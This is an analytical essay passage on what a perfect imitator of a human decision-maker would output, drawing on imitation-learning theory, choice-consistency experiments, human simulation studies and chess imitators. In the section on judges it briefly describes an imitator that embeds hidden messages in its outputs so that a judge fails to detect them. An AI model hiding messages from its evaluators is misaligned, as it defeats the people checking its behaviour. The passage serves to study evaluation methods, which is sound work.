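Johnson and colleagues' test on ambiguous images shows how inaccurate other methods' error estimates can be. More than 50 people had labelled each picture, and the task was to predict how the labels were distributed. A group of eight ordinary networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the real error was 0.053. The best model trained on pairs estimated 0.054, and its real error was 0.052. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by scrambling part of each picture and adding more classes.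 The ordinary networks still estimated 0.014, although their real error rose to 0.148. The pair model's estimate rose to 0.153 and its real error to 0.150.

In another test, the demonstrators crossed a frozen lake and always knew which patch was unsafe. The imitator could see the patch only half the time, and ordinary imitation would have made it cross at random when it couldn't. Each training pair consisted of two routes with the patch in the same place, so one route helped predict the other. When the patch was hidden, the imitator rejected routes across the lake and went around the lake instead.

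The result depends on what the two answers have in common. In the lake test they shared the location of the patch, while each pair of image labels shared only the picture and came from different people. Johnson and colleagues' method therefore counted differences between people as noise. The same choice arises for the clerk:

| What the two decisions share | Probability that she approves both | Variance that counts as the imitator's error |
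|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of request | 0.4225 | 0 |
| The kind of request and her mood | 0.5575 | 0.135 |
| Her complete brain state, if her brain is deterministic | 0.65 | 0.2275 |

An office can collect pairs of the first sort from different days and pairs of the second sort from the same day. Comparing them can reveal that something lasting about a day affects her decisions, and how strongly, even if nobody has thought of moods. Pairs that share her complete brain state would show whether she is random at the moment of choice, but nobody can collect those. Asking her twice is no substitute if she remembers her first answer.

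### How many demonstrations an imitator needs

The number of decisions needed to learn an expert's behavior might seem to offer another test. If she is deterministic, observing one decision in a given situation shows what she always does there. If she instead approves with probability 0.65, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,275 independent decisions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work out the difference for tasks with many steps. Their imitator picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a finite list Π that includes the expert's policy. They measure the gap between the total reward that the expert would earn on average and the total that the imitator would earn. After n demonstrations, with high probability, the gap is at most roughly

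deterministic expert: R · ln|Π| / n

stochastic expert: √(σ² · ln|Π| / n) + R · ln(n) · ln|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies on the list. The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward she can expect. It is zero for a deterministic expert. It is also zero for one who flips a coin between equally good options, so the slower rate applies only when the randomness has consequences.

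When σ² is large, shrinking the gap tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations from a deterministic expert and about 100 times as many from a stochastic one. If each step gives at most one unit of reward and the list of policies doesn't grow with the length of the task, doubling the number of steps doubles the demonstrations needed from a deterministic expert. It can quadruple the demonstrations needed from a stochastic expert, but only doubles them if no single action changes the expected total reward by much. Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate for stochastic experts is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the imitator can question the expert during training.

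An imitator's learning curve could therefore provide some evidence about its demonstrator. But "deterministic" in these theorems means that the recorded situation determines the action. If a clerk's brain is deterministic but the record omits their mood, the clerk counts as a stochastic expert and takes as long to imitate as one who is truly random. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues made a simulated walker deterministic by always taking the average of the actions its network proposed, but nobody can remove a human's variation that way.

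Adding deterministic rules to Π until one of them fits doesn't help either. If each demonstration is a single decision and Π contains every possible list of N decisions, then Π has 2ᴺ members and ln|Π| is 0.693 × N. After N demonstrations, dividing by N leaves a constant. With the factor of 8 in the full theorem, the limit on the gap is more than five times the largest possible gap. The N bits that made the list program need as many bits as the coin also cancel the deterministic expert's advantage in learning speed.

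## How consistently people repeat their choices

The clerk would notice if her office gave her the same request twice. In a laboratory, psychologists and economists can come close to repeating a choice unnoticed, because the choices there are similar enough for people to lose track of them. Their experiments show how often people contradict themselves and how well someone else can predict their choices.

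### The same gamble again

The practice of offering people the same choice repeatedly goes back to an attempt to measure what money is worth to them. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people bets for small amounts of real money. According to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), each bet paid *a* dollars with probability *p* and otherwise cost *b* dollars, and the person could accept or decline it. Mosteller and Nogee repeated the same offer several times and recorded the proportion of times the person accepted.

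They assumed that someone who makes the same choice many times under identical conditions will pick the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and will pick each option equally often if indifferent. Suppose a person is offered a bet with even odds of winning a prize or losing five cents. The person accepts 10% of the time when the prize is 7 cents, 50% when it is 11 cents and 95% when it is 16 cents. On this assumption, winning 11 cents would raise the person's utility as much as losing five cents would lower it.

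Making a person the same offer repeatedly puts the repeated-trial reading into practice, because it makes the person's acceptance rate measurable. The rate doesn't show why the person accepted sometimes and refused at other times, so it is equally compatible with randomness in the person and with unrecorded causes.

Later researchers have often reported how many people reverse their choices. When economists asked people to choose twice from the same set of lotteries, 28% chose differently the second time, close to the 25% that King reports for survey questions. But a reversal rate alone doesn't show how undecided each person was. If everyone chose one option with the same probability p, independently each time, two choices would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a rate of 28% would mean that p was about 0.83. The rate would also be 28% if 56% of people were equally likely to choose either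 option each time and the other 44% never changed their answer. Researchers would need more than two choices from each person to tell these cases apart.

Reversals might also come from the experiment itself. Researchers usually shuffle the questions, so a repeated gamble follows a different question the second time, which could affect the choice. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) controlled the order in two experiments and found that matching it had no effect on consistency. They concluded that such features of an experiment matter little compared with noise inside the person. This gives the intrinsic reading some support because it removes one outside cause, but it doesn't show what the internal noise consists of.

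People's choices also became more consistent with repetition, but no closer to the option with the higher expected value. They seem to have settled into their own answers without learning better ones. This change over time complicates the repeated-trial reading, because if someone accepts a bet on 60% of early occasions and 80% of later ones, the overall rate of 70% describes neither period.

### Showing the same stimulus twice

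Perception researchers use a more controlled version of repetition called the *double-pass* method. They show someone a series of ambiguous stimuli, later show exactly the same stimuli again, and count how often the two answers differ. In *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, for example, people looked at 201 noisy striped patches and said whether the stripes leaned left or right. After every 67 patches, they saw the same 67 again.

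An observer with no internal noise would give the same answer both times they saw a patch, even if it was wrong. Consistency therefore measures something different from accuracy. If a person always misjudges a certain patch, anyone who knows this can predict the error.

The method can also show that apparent noise came from the stimulus. Kang, Ratcliff and Voskuilen reanalysed experiments in which stimuli typically reappeared about a hundred trials later. People repeated their answers more often than models with only internal variability predicted. Stimuli of the same type and difficulty can differ in their random details, which evidently pushed people towards one answer or the other. A researcher who recorded only the type and difficulty would have mistaken this influence for randomness in the person. This fits the observer reading, because the probability changes once the observer knows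 the details.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) applied the method to reasoning. People saw a rapid sequence of tilted patterns, presented as cards, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured certain tilts, but the decks overlapped a lot, so people had to combine evidence from the whole sequence to answer well. They made more errors than an ideal reasoner would.

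Two preliminary experiments showed where those errors came from. People could tell tilts apart to within about 2.4 degrees when they judged a single card. Poor eyesight alone would explain their errors on whole sequences only if that figure were about 21 degrees. The variability also grew with the number of cards, which noise in choosing the final answer would not explain. In Drugowitsch and colleagues' model, the way people interpreted and combined the evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in the other.

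Deterministic miscalculation could also produce such errors, as the review *Noise in Cognition* points out. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore recruited 20 more people, analysed data from 18 of them, and secretly repeated every sequence. No one reported noticing. People's answers should have been more consistent across repeats if the errors were fixed habits than if they arose afresh each time.

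A simplified case shows how agreement reveals the mix. Consider sequences in which the evidence is evenly balanced between two decks, so that the person's own errors decide the answer. Let ρ be the share of the error variance that stays the same when a sequence comes back. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

People repeat their choice half the time if their errors are entirely fresh (ρ = 0), about 61% of the time if a third of the error variance is fixed (ρ = 1/3), and always if their errors are entirely fixed (ρ = 1).

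Drugowitsch and colleagues found that stable biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, accounted for 33% of people's excess errors with two decks and 37% with three. People were less consistent when the same cards came back in a different order, although the order didn't change the total evidence. The rest of the excess errors followed no pattern that depended on the cards. With two decks, people lost about 29% of the information in each card to this unstructured part.

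This is good evidence for variation within people even when the problem stays the same. The procedure also comes close to Lazarsfeld's brainwashing in practice, since people answered the same question again without recognising it. The evidence supports both the intrinsic and the repeated-trial readings.

Drugowitsch and colleagues go further and claim that their result sets an upper bound on the "ultimate predictability" of human choices. That claim is too strong, because their analysis counts as noise anything that differs between the two showings and doesn't depend on the cards. They checked for slowly drifting biases and found none, and they modeled lapses of attention separately. But a memory that came to mind during only one showing could be fully determined and still count as noise. The bound therefore applies to an observer who sees only the cards and the earlier choices, not to one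 who can also see what is happening in the person's brain.

Researchers who later looked for the same division in exploratory choices, in which people try an option to learn about it, attributed at least 14% of the variability to deterministic processing of the stimulus. They described the rest, up to 86%, as truly random, but allowed that deterministic causes unrelated to the stimulus might produce it. Both parts grew in proportion as exploring became more valuable, so people may be able to increase their variability when it is useful.

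### People who vary on purpose

Economists have three main explanations for inconsistent choices. People's tastes may change from moment to moment, they may make mistakes, or they may want to vary their choices. Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment to separate these explanations in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published 2017).

In one part of an experiment, people answered the same questions about lotteries several times, far apart and without warning, as in earlier experiments. In the other part, the experimenters told people they would face the same question three times in a row, so they knew about the repetition and their tastes had little time to change. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question in both parts, and people who varied a lot in one part also tended to vary a lot in the other. On some questions, some people paid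 a small fee to have a simulated coin decide for them.

People may give different answers to the same question to hedge. Suppose an experimenter asks a question three times and pays out on one of the answers, chosen at random. A person who picks the safe option twice and the risky one once has a 1/3 chance of getting the risky option, a mix they couldn't get by giving the same answer every time.

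Further experiments suggest that many people like such mixtures. In the study with the 28% reversal rate, 53% of people let a free coin flip decide. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of choices in which one option stayed the same while the other gradually changed, and allowed them to randomise on every line. Most people randomised on most questions, over very wide ranges of values, which suggests that they don't randomise only when they are almost indifferent.

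Economists still disagree about how much ordinary inconsistency is deliberate. An experiment designed to compare explanations of mixing attributed most of it to noisy choice and only a small part to a settled preference for mixtures. The strong correlation between the two parts of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment fits both explanations, because people who like to mix and people who choose noisily would both vary their choices in both parts.

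A probability belongs to a person most clearly when she deliberately randomizes, because she chose the probability herself. If the clerk decides to settle a borderline request by flipping a fair coin, an imitator that gives approval a probability of 0.5 has copied her policy exactly, even if the coin's flight is deterministic. This gives the intrinsic reading only limited support, because she contributes the decision to use the coin but not the chance outcome.

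Deliberate variation also makes it harder to measure probabilities by asking repeatedly. Suppose the clerk expects three identical requests and plans to approve two and refuse one, in no particular order. Her probability of approving the first is 2/3. If she approves it, her probability of approving the second is 1/2, and if she approves that too, she will refuse the third. Her approval rate is 2/3 whatever the order, but someone who knows the plan and has seen the first two decisions can predict the last one perfectly. The three decisions together have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2.75 bits for three independent decisions with the same approval rate.

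### Trying to be random

If the clerk has no coin, she has to produce the mixture herself, and people do this badly. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) describes a basic consensus that people's attempts at random sequences contain systematic patterns that make them predictable.

In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to name digits from 1 to 9 at random, one per second. Each student produced two series of 300 digits with a seven-minute break between them. The researchers used patterns in one series to predict the other. Guessing at random would be right 11% of the time, and always guessing the student's favourite digit was right 14% of the time. Predictions that also used the previous seven digits were right 27% of the time on average,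 and 46% for the most predictable student.

The patterns also differed from person to person. Given two series by one student and one by another, the method could identify the odd one out in up to 88% of cases. Schulz and colleagues compare this to a mental fingerprint.

In *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016) analysed sequences from 30 undergraduates, who had each written down 1,000 imaginary coin tosses and tried to make them statistically indistinguishable from real ones. In stretches of ten tosses, the students produced five heads and five tails more often than a real coin would. Their overall proportions therefore looked fair, but a model that used each person's last few tosses predicted the next one wrongly 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

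A single model for all 30 people did much worse, with an error rate of 46%, because people had opposite habits. For 20 of them, the previous call clearly influenced the next, but some tended to switch and others to repeat. Suppose one person switches 70% of the time, another repeats 70% of the time, and each calls heads half the time. Their pooled data would contain as many switches as repeats, so a single model couldn't be right more than 50% of the time, whereas a separate model for each person would be right 70% of the time.

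These results are consistent with the idea of an action distribution, because π(heads | h) is conditioned on the whole history h and so can differ from a person's overall frequency of heads. But they show that reading a probability off a long-run frequency can be misleading. The repeated-trial reading requires counting only the occasions on which the same person had just made the same calls. On the observer reading, the forecast improves as the observer learns more. A person who sincerely intends to give heads a probability of 0.5 also may not be doing so.

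Even so, most of the uncertainty remained. If every forecast had the same 61% chance of being right, each call would still have about 0.965 bits of uncertainty, down from 1 bit. A more flexible method did not significantly improve on Shteingart and Loewenstein's model, and more data from each person would have helped little. They suggest that the remaining uncertainty might come from unrecorded outside influences, from a complicated or chaotic mental strategy, or from small variations in nerve cells that the brain amplifies. They don't know of an experiment that could distinguish between the last two.

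How random the sequences look also depends on the test. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* confirms that people produce some short patterns much more often than others. But human sequences closely resemble truly random ones on measures suited to someone who sees only a short stretch at a time. A forecaster might therefore reasonably treat a person's choices as fair coin flips when looking at a short window, but not when using the whole record.

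Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, argue that the same mental process makes people noisier than they should be in most tasks and too predictable when they try to be random. On their account, the mind searches for answers by moving from one possibility to a nearby one, and tends to keep going in the same direction. An experimenter who sees only one answer can't tell where the search had got to, so the answer looks noisy. A long series of answers shows the path of the search, so the pattern becomes visible. They tested this by asking people to draw at random from uneven and newly learned distributions, and found the same deviations. If they are right, some of the apparent randomness in a single decision comes from a hidden state that later decisions reveal.

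### A model of everyone

Shteingart and Loewenstein's pooled model covered 30 people and one task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. Its input includes a person's earlier choices in the session, so its predictions can in principle reflect whether that person tends to switch or repeat.

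Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model of human cognition, and critics have objected to that claim more than to the model's predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur doesn't propose any mental mechanisms. It adds that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It says Centaur's defenders therefore rely on functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does, without arguing for it.

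These objections matter more to someone who hopes that good predictions will reveal what the probabilities are than to someone who only wants an imitator, which just has to produce the right outputs. As with the pupils in Holland's example, a well-calibrated 0.7 from Centaur would look the same whether each person chose randomly or was certain to choose as they did and the model couldn't tell which way. *Not Even Wrong*'s point about non-human data illustrates this, because if a model can predict regularities from any source, its success doesn't show that this particular source is random.

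The lack of a mechanism could also become a practical problem in situations unlike any of the 160 experiments. A correct account of how people decide might still apply there, but a model that has learned only which choices tend to follow which descriptions has less basis for predicting what people will choose.

### Agreement with oneself two weeks later

Simulating a particular person is harder than predicting a typical one. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) judged each simulation against how consistently that person answered. An automated interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their interview.

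The predictions matched 69% of the answers, while random guessing would have matched 27%. Two weeks later, the participants took the survey again and matched 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the model's accuracy for each person by that person's consistency gave an average *normalized accuracy* of 0.85. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it each person's answers to other survey questions along with the interview. The model matched about 73% of the answers, while the participants matched about 80% of their own when retested.

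Normalising makes the comparison fairer, because nobody should expect a simulation to be right every time about people who change their answers. But it may lead readers to treat 1.0 as a perfect score. The retest score is what a predictor would get by copying each person's previous answers, and a different predictor could score higher.

The clerk's case shows how large the gap above it can be. Suppose the office compares her first decisions on two days, two weeks apart, on requests of the same kind. Her moods on the two days are unrelated, so her decisions agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545.

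| Predictor of her first decision | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats her decision from two weeks ago | 0.545 | 1.00 |
| Draws "approve" with probability 0.65 | 0.545 | 1.00 |
| Always predicts "approve" | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Knows her mood and predicts the likelier action | 0.89 | 1.63 |
| Knows her complete brain state, if her brain is deterministic | 1 | 1.83 |

Her retest score includes mood changes as noise, so a predictor that can see her mood can exceed the score. The score can be a ceiling only for a predictor that ignores her current state and varies its answers as she does. A predictor that always answers "approve" needs no knowledge of her mood and still beats the score, because it doesn't add its own variation to hers.

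Personality scores show the same effect. If scores from two sessions correlate at 0.95, a predictor that gave everyone's true score, free of random error, would correlate with a single session at √0.95, or about 0.975. The original paper divided the model's correlation by the retest correlation itself. The revision also reports a standard correction that divides by the square root, which raises its best result from 0.86 to 0.88.

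What counts as noise also depends on how long the researchers wait before repeating a question. If the clerk decides two such requests on the same day, her decisions agree with probability 0.815, because her mood is the same for both. Drugowitsch and colleagues appear to have repeated their card sequences within a single session, so a mood that lasted all day would have counted as a stable bias. Over two weeks such a mood counts as noise, and over two years real changes of opinion would too. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks on 131 questions with the reliability estimated from surveys that had reinterviewed people at two-year intervals. The two-week consistency was higher on 108 of the questions.

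Comparing a predictor with a retest is more informative when the predictor does much worse. The participants also played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices in the two sessions differed by 0.21 on average. Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the information it had about them, which was about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for each game (0.28). The participants' choices correlated at 0.90 across the two sessions, so most of the differences between people were stable. The simulations therefore missed something lasting about these people, which noise in the participants' choices doesn't explain.

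The survey results are weak evidence that a person's current state also matters. The simulations in the revision matched about 73% of the answers from the first session but only about 71% of those from two weeks later. All the model's information about each person came from the first session, so its predictions may have partly reflected how that person felt or thought that day. People may also have answered less carefully the second time, which would lower the score even if their mood hadn't changed. A second interview on the day of the retest would help separate these explanations. If current state matters, a model that used this interview should predict the later answers better than the earlier ones.

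## What a perfect imitator must output under each reading

An imitator that always approves the first request of the day agrees with the clerk 65% of the time, but the clerk's own decisions on two separate days agree only 54.5% of the time. It would be odd to conclude that the imitator resembles the clerk more than she resembles herself. Agreement is only one thing an office could want from a copy of her, and there are at least four outputs that an imitator could aim for:

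- *A fresh sample*: the imitator draws an action at random from the clerk's action distribution.
- *The very action*: the imitator does whatever she would have done with this request.
- *The likeliest action*: the imitator always takes the action with the highest probability.
- *The intended action*: the imitator does what she was trying to do, without her slips.

If the human always responded to the same history in the same way, and always did what she intended, a perfect imitator's output would be the same under all four readings. The outputs differ because her decisions vary, and each reading explains that variation differently.

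### Matching the targets to the readings

On the intrinsic reading, the clerk's odds are a fact about her, so a perfect imitator has the same odds and should draw fresh samples. She is strict today, so it should approve the request on her desk with probability 0.20, which it can do only if it has information about her mood. The repeated-trial reading also supports fresh samples, because sampling at the right frequency gives the right approval rate in the long run. But if the trials take place on different days, that frequency is 0.65, so the correct output depends on the choice of reference class.

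On the observer reading, 0.65 is a forecast, and a forecast alone doesn't determine what to do. People who think there is a 65% chance of rain usually take an umbrella. They don't leave it at home on 35% of such mornings to match the forecast. Similarly, if the office wants the imitator to agree with the clerk as often as possible, the imitator should take the likeliest action. Suppose it approves with probability q. Then

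P(agreement) = 0.65q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.30q

The imitator's agreement with her is highest when q = 1, so any randomness in its choice lowers that agreement. Even after training with log loss, the designer still has to decide how the system turns its probabilities into an action.

Trying to match the clerk's exact action assumes that there is a fact about what she would have done. There clearly is one if she decides the request alongside the imitator. If the imitator decides in her place, there is still a fact if her brain is deterministic. But if chance plays a part in her decisions, asking what she would have done is like asking how an untossed coin would have landed. It would have landed on one side or the other, but it is hard to find anything in the world that makes "heads" the correct answer. In that case, an imitator could copy only her probability of approving the request.

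Taylor and colleagues' ideal system does what a trusted human "would have done", given time to think. Taken literally, this means the very action she would have taken with that time, which she may not really have had. Even if there is a fact about which action that is, an imitator that aims for it but can't see her brain state has to guess, and its best guess is the likeliest action. It therefore behaves like an imitator that aims for the likeliest action.

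Outputting the intended action fits a version of the intrinsic reading in which noise in the brain disturbs a settled intention. The other two readings give no reason to separate intentions from mistakes, because a refusal rate of 35% includes any requests the clerk refused by mistake, and a good observer should expect some mistakes from her.

### Agreement and refusals

Agreement can hide large differences in what an imitator does. The clerk refuses 35% of first requests over the long run. The table compares several imitators with her on both measures:

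| How the imitator decides the first request of the day | Agreement with the clerk | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves with probability 0.65 | 54.5% | 35% |
| Always approves | 65% | 0% |
| Sees her mood and approves with probability 0.95 or 0.20 | 81.5% | 35% |
| Sees her mood and takes the likelier action | 89% | 40% |
| Takes the very action she would have taken | 100% | 35% |

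Of 1,000 first requests, she would refuse about 350, and the imitator that always approves would grant all of them. The imitator that approves with probability 0.65 would grant only about 228 of them, but it would also refuse about 228 requests that she would approve. An office that worries more about wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals could reasonably prefer the second imitator, even though it agrees with her less often.

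Knowing her mood reduces both kinds of error, but always taking the likelier action still distorts the imitator's behavior. It approves every request on lenient days, including the 5% she would refuse, and refuses every request on strict days, including the 20% she would approve.

### A whole day of decisions

An imitator can match the clerk's approval rate and still get her days wrong. Her mood affects every request on the same day, so her decisions tend to go the same way. If she receives two requests of this kind, the probability that she approves both is

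0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.5575

An imitator that draws each decision independently with probability 0.65 approves both less often, and it has far too many mixed days:

| Two requests on the same day | The clerk | Independent draws at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 55.75% | 42.25% |
| Approves one and refuses the other | 18.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses both | 25.75% | 12.25% |

With ten requests a day, she approves all ten on about 36% of days, but an imitator that draws each decision independently would do so on only about 1.3%. Applicants who compared decisions would soon notice that the imitator seemed much more erratic than she was.

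The imitator can reproduce the clerk's pattern by treating its own first decision as if she had made it. If it approves the first request, it approves the second with probability 0.5575/0.65, or about 0.86. If it refuses the first, it approves the second with probability 0.26. It then approves both requests on 55.75% of days, as she does. An imitator could get the same result by drawing a mood each morning, lenient with probability 0.6, and acting in that mood all day.

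The imitator still agrees with her on each request 54.5% of the time. Its first decision was a random draw unrelated to her real mood, so it may act lenient on a day when she is strict. But it now matches her on both requests about 39% of the time, compared with 31% for independent draws, because a match on one request makes a match on the other more likely.

On the observer reading, the probability that today's clerk would approve the second request is still 0.65 after the imitator approves the first, because the imitator has learned nothing about her. On the repeated-trial reading, applied to whole days, the imitator must match how often her days contain two approvals, which requires a probability of 0.86. An observer can also match that rate, but only by forecasting her whole day and drawing a complete sequence of decisions from that forecast. Cohen's proposal to sample consecutive machine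 actions jointly has the same effect.

### When the world depends on the hidden state

The clerk's imitator can treat its own decisions as evidence about her mood because her mood affects only her decisions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong when the hidden state also affects how the world responds.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An imitator has watched many experts do this but doesn't know where the prize is this time, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, it becomes certain that the box it picked contains the prize, even though the correct probability is still one half.

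Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It comes from using the wrong rule to update beliefs about the hidden state z after an action a and the world's response o:

if an expert chose a: P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) · P(a | z) · P(o | z, a)

if the imitator chose a: P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) · P(o | z, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the imitator chose without knowing z. Such an action, called an *intervention*, isn't evidence about z, so the term P(a | z) drops out. The imitator can still learn about z from what happens after it acts.

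The clerk's office would have this problem if the clerk were strict on exactly the days when the office's bank account was nearly empty, and the imitator couldn't see the balance. Suppose half of the approved payments bounce on those days and 5% bounce on other days. The imitator approves a request and the payment bounces. If it treats the approval as the clerk's, it assigns a 42% probability to the account being healthy and approves the next request with probability 0.51. If it treats the approval as its own, those probabilities fall to 13% and 0.30.

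Ortega and colleagues also simulated an expert who knew which of five slot-machine arms was best and pulled it 60% of the time. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. Imitators that didn't know the best arm made 20 pulls in each of three runs. Imitators that treated their own pulls as an expert's ended up repeating a wrong arm in two of the three runs. Those that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the result is what the mathematics predicts.

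*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice, even if they can't see it. The car hasn't heard the forecast, and it could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. The error is largest when the expert's actions reveal much more about the hidden state than the world's responses do. If the responses are very informative, the imitator soon corrects itself.

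But treating every action as an intervention would make the imitator a poor copy of the original clerk. Nothing that happens in the office reveals her mood, so an imitator that did not condition on its own past decisions would go back to approving each request with probability 0.65, and its days would look erratic again. While the clerk is away, nothing can contradict the mood the imitator acts out. A bank balance is different, because the actual balance determines whether payments bounce, whatever the imitator assumes. Vuorio and colleagues likewise distinguish their problem from one in which the hidden factor affects only the expert.

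A perfect imitator therefore has to know what kind of hidden state causes the clerk's variation. A record of who chose each action doesn't show whether she was strict because of her mood or because of the account. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and that recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough to identify those reasons.

One remedy they describe is to let the imitator act during training and have the expert, who knows the hidden state, say what she would have done at each step. The imitator is then trained with log loss on her answers instead of its own actions. Vuorio and colleagues avoid asking the expert by having the imitator explore first and learn how the world's responses depend on the hidden state. They prove that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions, which no office's records meet. The hidden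 state must stay the same throughout each demonstration, and every combination of situation and action must recur infinitely often in it.

### Fooling a judge

Taylor and colleagues reward an imitator for fooling a second system. Their method suggests defining an imitator as perfect if no judge, or *distinguisher*, can tell its behaviour from the person's better than by guessing. This definition doesn't mention probabilities in the person.

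Suppose a judge sees one first-of-the-day decision, which is equally likely to come from the clerk or the imitator. The best possible judge is right with probability

½ + d/2

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the imitator approves with probability 0.65, d is zero and the judge can only guess. If the imitator always approves, d is 0.35 and the judge is right 67.5% of the time. The test therefore favours a fresh sample over the likeliest action, although the likeliest action agrees with the clerk more often.

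What counts as a perfect imitator depends on what the judge knows, much as the probability depends on what the observer knows under the observer reading. If the judge sees both decisions from days with two requests, independent draws at 0.65 no longer pass, because d is 0.27 and the judge can be right 63.5% of the time. An imitator that treats its first decision as evidence of its mood does pass. But it fails if the judge also knows the clerk's real mood that day, because the judge would then be right 68% of the time from the first decision alone. If the clerk's brain is deterministic and the judge knows its complete state, the imitator must output the exact action she takes.

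The judge's skill also matters. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a human who always solves Sudoku puzzles and an imitator that can't. A judge can expose the imitator by checking its answers, even if the judge couldn't have solved the puzzles. But if the human produces photos of cat drawings and the imitator produces similar photos containing hidden messages, a judge who can't detect the messages will pass the imitator, even though the difference could be important.

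Scoring the imitator by log loss on the human's real answers avoids the hidden messages, because adding them doesn't improve its score. But it is hard to tell from the score whether the imitator is bad in absolute terms. An office that measured an average log loss of 0.647 on first requests wouldn't know whether this was the best possible result or a better imitator could reach 0.319 by noticing the human's mood. A judge who could tell the imitator from the human would at least show that the imitator was missing something.

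### Imitators that outplay people

Maia, a neural network that predicts human chess moves, imitates people by always playing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions of Maia, each trained on 12 million games by players whose skill ratings fell within a 100-point range.

At their best, the versions matched 51% to 53% of human moves. Ordinary chess programs did worse, even when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened them to play at a human level. Versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, matched 33% to 41%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish looked made it easier to beat but did not make its moves more typical of weak players. A system can therefore win as often as the people it copies while choosing quite different moves.

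Maia has the opposite problem. It predicts moves well but plays too strongly. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version plays above the ratings of the players it learned from. The paper compares playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to facing a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

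*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this should happen. The paper's idealised learner exactly matches the average of its teachers' distributions. If the learner samples from that average, its expected score is the average of its teachers' expected scores, so it can't beat the best teacher. This result assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation. The paper leaves open whether a learner that gave better teachers more weight could do better.

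The result changes if the learner lowers its *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most likely actions. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. In the usual formula, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the clerk's 0.65 becomes 0.78. Near zero, the most likely action gets almost all the probability, which works like a majority vote among the teachers.

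The same can happen with a single teacher. Suppose a player picks at random from 20 legal moves 30% of the time and otherwise plays the single best move. This player makes the best move 71.5% of the time. A learner that samples from the player's distribution matches that rate, but one that always picks the most likely move makes the best move every time. The improvement comes from removing the player's random variation, not from combining the choices of several players.

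Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks only on games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. The researchers suggest that its training data were less diverse, and they found that those players' moves varied less in common positions. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from large improvements in a few positions, where sampling would sometimes have produced a serious mistake.

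Taking the most likely action can also make an imitator worse than the people it imitates. If 40% of players find the right move in some position and 60% make the same mistake, the imitator always makes that mistake. Anderson and colleagues report that Maia predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible blunders, so some blunders are common enough to be the most likely move. Whether an imitator outplays people therefore depends on whether people tend to make different mistakes or the same one.

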